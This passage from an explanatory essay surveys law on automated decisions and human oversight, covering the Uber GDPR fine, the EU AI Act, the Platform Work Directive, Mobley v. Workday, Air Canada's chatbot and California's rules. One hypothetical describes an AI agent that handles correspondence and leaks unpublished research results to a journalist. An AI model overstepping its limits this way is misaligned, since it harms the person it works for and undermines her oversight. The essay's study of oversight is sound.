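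The size of the fine reflects Uber's revenue more than the drivers' losses. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber, and the authority set this one at about 1.85%. None of it goes to the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. Large GDPR fines often change on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

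Because the regulator found that nobody was involved, this case is easier than most and does not settle how carefully a reviewer has to look. Mondaq reports that the regulator also said human review must be effective and able to change the outcome. If the appeal court accepts that people did review permanent removals, it may have to examine what those reviews consisted of.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. The change would let a firm automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This was still a proposal when the authority fined Uber. The United Kingdom already has a looser rule. Since its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a firm there can also justify automation by its own legitimate interests, provided that it informs people and offers them a human review.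 Mills & Reeve warn that this does not mean Uber's process would have been legal there.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR applies whatever technology a firm uses, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. Its high-risk category includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, monitor workers, or influence promotion and dismissal. It also covers systems that allocate tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, and most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness.

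Ordinary pricing and stock ordering are not on the high-risk list, although pricing life and health insurance for individuals is. Some decisions about labour may fall outside it too. A ride-hailing system that matches drivers by distance alone does not obviously use their behaviour or traits, but giving better trips to highly rated drivers would. A fixed rule that workers are dismissed after six errors in a year may not count as AI, but Article 22 could still apply to it.

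The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work.

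These duties match much of what makes review effective, but they do not include a test of whether review works. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. For hiring and worker management, it also does not require her to approve each decision. A firm could train a reviewer, give her full authority and still send her 400 outputs a day. She could argue that "support" includes enough time, but no court has settled this.

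Firms also have longer to prepare for the Act's duties on hiring and worker-management systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone them. The postponement to 2 December 2027 entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

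Article 14 is harder to apply to AI agents, because they take many small steps instead of producing one output for a person to check. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. She gains little from the agent if she approves every reply, but if she looks only at monthly patterns, she may learn too late that it has sent unpublished results to a journalist.

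Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an AI agent do most of her oversight before it starts work. She would write down what the agent may do, which values it should respect and when it must stop and ask her. For example, she could forbid it to share unpublished work and require it to pass on every message from a journalist. Afterwards she would inspect the logs and revise the instructions. Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They want it to supplement intervention during the agent's work, since the agent must still stop and ask her in the cases she has specified.

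Their account can also help a firm trace the source of a failure. The person in charge may have left out a necessary limit, the developers may have translated it badly into the agent's settings, the agent may not have followed it, or nobody may have read the logs. Baum and colleagues think the person who set the instructions should answer for the result even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. They mean that she is morally answerable, which does not necessarily make her legally liable. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not estimate how many harmful actions such instructions would prevent.

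### A stronger rule for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. A platform cannot rely on the exceptions in Article 22 to leave the decision to software, even with the worker's consent.

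A platform must give the worker written reasons for such a decision. She can ask for a review, and the platform has to answer within two weeks. It must also evaluate the effects of its automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

Platforms must have enough competent reviewers with the authority to override the software. The directive protects these reviewers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which addresses the fear that a boss will punish them for disagreeing with the model. It can't easily prevent subtler penalties, such as being passed over for promotion.

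EU governments have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive generally does not bind private companies directly, so a worker's protections under it depend on her own country's law. A late or narrow national law could leave a courier relying on the GDPR. If governments meet the deadline, platform workers will have these protections a year before the AI Act's duties begin for other employers.

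### Can the supplier of a hiring tool be liable?

In the United States, no general law gives workers a right to a human decision. The Contrarian, an opinion site, reports that Amazon dismissed Stephen Normandin, a delivery driver in Phoenix, by letter after his efficiency scores fell, without involving his manager. Workers and job applicants who challenge an automated decision usually have to show that it broke another law, most often one against discrimination.

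Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and none hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Much of his case, *Mobley v. Workday*, rests on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient business reason, even if nobody intended that.

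The US Supreme Court decided in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory earlier stage of hiring. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a tool passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women on to recruiters. Women pass at two thirds of the men's rate, below the four-fifths level that American agencies use as a rough warning sign. The final result would still look equal if the recruiters then hired 30 men and 30 women. However carefully the recruiters review applicants, they cannot help those the tool screened out, because they see only the 500 who passed.

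Workday first argued that its customers do the hiring. In January 2024 the court agreed that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency and dismissed the case, but let him try again. In July it allowed his revised claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent to proceed, according to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated the rejection of applicants to the software. The court noted his allegation that the software was "participating in the decision-making process", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII*.

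The judge, Rita Lin, did not extend this to every software supplier. A spreadsheet or email program would not count as an agent, because employers have not delegated responsibility to it, according to the law firm Seyfarth. A firm that sorts applicants in a spreadsheet has to choose the sorting rule itself, whereas Workday's tools allegedly recommend and reject people using their own criteria.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. She disagreed and held that an agent can be directly liable for its own part in hiring (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from California was enough to connect the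 claims to the state, even for applicants who live elsewhere.

The judge also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out. She removed a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff. She did so because the applicants had not obtained permission to add it, and did not decide whether it was right. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

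These rulings decide only which claims may go forward. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that Workday's tools consider only job qualifications and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court could judge its effects for everyone at once. Workday replied on 10 November 2026 that the case involves three separate features, which each employer switches on and configures for itself. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of them.

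Workday added that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare how often similar applicants reached an interview with and without each feature. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

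Employers will still be liable for discrimination if Mobley wins. Montgomery points out that buying a screening tool instead of building one does not remove that liability. Holding the supplier liable too would give applicants a second company to sue and give the supplier a stronger reason to test for discrimination across all its customers.

### A chatbot's promise

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

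The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Stating the policy correctly elsewhere on the site did not excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

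The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Its reasoning is still hard for a firm to avoid, since software cannot own money or pay compensation. Montgomery contrasts Air Canada's defence, which was in effect that the software had acted on its own, with Workday's, which is that people made the decisions. In her view, a firm can choose whichever account moves the responsibility elsewhere. Her warning about incentives is fair, but Workday's defence could be true for some employers, and a court can test it by finding out what their recruiters saw and changed.

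### California's definition of human involvement

California regulates automated employment decisions through two sets of rules. The first, in force since 1 October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated systems and requires employers to keep relevant records for four years. An employer that has tested its system for bias can use the results in its defence, and an applicant can use a lack of testing as evidence against the employer.

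The second comes from the state's privacy regulator and took effect on 1 January 2026, but firms already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to meet the main duties. They will have to notify people before using a system to make decisions on hiring, pay, work allocation or dismissal and, if asked, explain how it reached a decision. In some cases they must also let people opt out or appeal to a person.

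These duties apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To prevent that, the regulations require a human reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the word "solely" in Article 22. A recruiter who looks only at a green, yellow or red rating would fail it, even if she could reject any applicant.

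The definition also lets an employer choose between paying for real review, which avoids the notices, and automating decisions and providing the notices. If it claims to review decisions but its staff only click to approve them, it risks breaking the rules without knowing it, so it has a reason to measure what reviewers do.

California's legislature tried to go further with the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The governor vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad. The Contrarian reports that a revised bill had passed the state senate by August 2026. It also reports that, since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been barred from citing their use of an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination complaint.

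### What directors must oversee

Directors can delegate decisions, but they remain responsible for supervising the delegation. An English court held this in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), after one trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings bank. The same principle applies naturally to decisions delegated to a model. A board does not have to approve each price or loan, but it needs to know which important decisions the firm has delegated and who supervises them.

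In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders can sue directors who fail in this duty. The standard, from the *Caremark* case of 1996, is hard to meet because shareholders must show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim proceed against the board of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the company's most important legal risk.

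A lender whose models approve most of its loans has a similar reason to monitor discrimination at board level. The directors could ask for regular reports on rejection rates, complaints and test results, and make sure that someone independent of the models' developers can bring them bad news. If the reports show a problem, the directors need to record their response. A clothing shop's board could reasonably leave it to managers to monitor the error rate of its discount model.

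Courts treat a model differently if all it does is lose money. In a 2009 case against Citigroup's directors, a Delaware court refused to hold them personally liable for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages. Judges do not want to second-guess ordinary business risks. A board that relied on an overoptimistic model to buy houses could cost shareholders a great deal without breaching this duty, although it might face a separate claim if it misled shareholders.

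Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. A model is none of these, so directors would have a stronger claim to this protection if a competent person had tested the forecast they used and could explain its limits. They could then show whom they had relied on and why.

Fagan expects these duties to matter less as firms automate more. If software can calculate the best decision, there is less business judgement for the law to supervise, and a manager becomes more like a trustee whose main task is to protect the company's property. This may be true of a company that runs one simple automated service. In most firms, though, someone must still use judgement to choose what the software should maximise and how much risk to accept.

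### Does mandatory oversight make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let officials override the algorithm, and others demand that human involvement be "meaningful". They all assume that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that the evidence does not support this assumption.

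Second, he argues that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone by saying that an official will check it. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

The experiments on review give the first argument some support. In one of them, managers reviewing what they believed was an AI tool's work found only about 41% of the errors. But people also improved some decisions, as the car-parts merchants did with growing products. The evidence therefore shows only that a legislator can't assume oversight will work.

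One reply is that human involvement serves purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses her income may want to explain herself to someone who can change the decision, even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software. Mills & Reeve take a similar view of the Uber case and advise firms to keep a human available for people who feel that an automated decision was unfair to them.

An appeal can also work better than routine review, because the person affected brings new information. Suppose software suspends 1,000 drivers and 50 of the suspensions are wrong. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 and catches 41% of the errors corrects about 20. If she instead hears only appeals, from 30 of the wrongly suspended drivers and 95 of the others, she has eight times as long for each case, and a driver can tell her about a closed road, for example. If she recognises 80% of the 30 wrong suspensions,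 she corrects 24.

The drivers in those 24 cases still lose income while they wait, and 20 others never appeal. Some may not know they can. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to have a person intervene. When even a short suspension does serious harm, an appeal is therefore a poor substitute for checking the decision beforehand.

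Another reply is that badly designed oversight should be improved. Baum and colleagues accept that reviewing individual outputs often fails, so they move more of the oversight to limits set in advance. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers, and California requires them to analyse other information. Both rules also address known weaknesses. Green could answer that these rules still describe the conditions for good review without requiring anyone to show that it happened.

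His alternative is to regulate the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If people can't oversee the system well enough, the agency would have to improve it or do without it.

The proposal concerns governments, and parts of it don't suit businesses. A retailer can't hold a public vote on its staffing software, and publishing the details could reveal trade secrets. Firms also bear some of the cost of their own mistakes. But a rejected applicant or a suspended driver often has no more say in the firm's choice of software than a citizen has in an agency's.

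A legislator could keep the requirement for evidence and replace the public vote with a regulator or an independent auditor. A firm that wanted to rely on human review as a safeguard would first have to test it, for instance by planting 100 errors among real cases. If its reviewers caught 41, their true catch rate would probably be between about 31% and 51%. That range is wide, but even at the top of it the regulator could conclude that the reviewers could not be the firm's main protection against wrongful dismissals.
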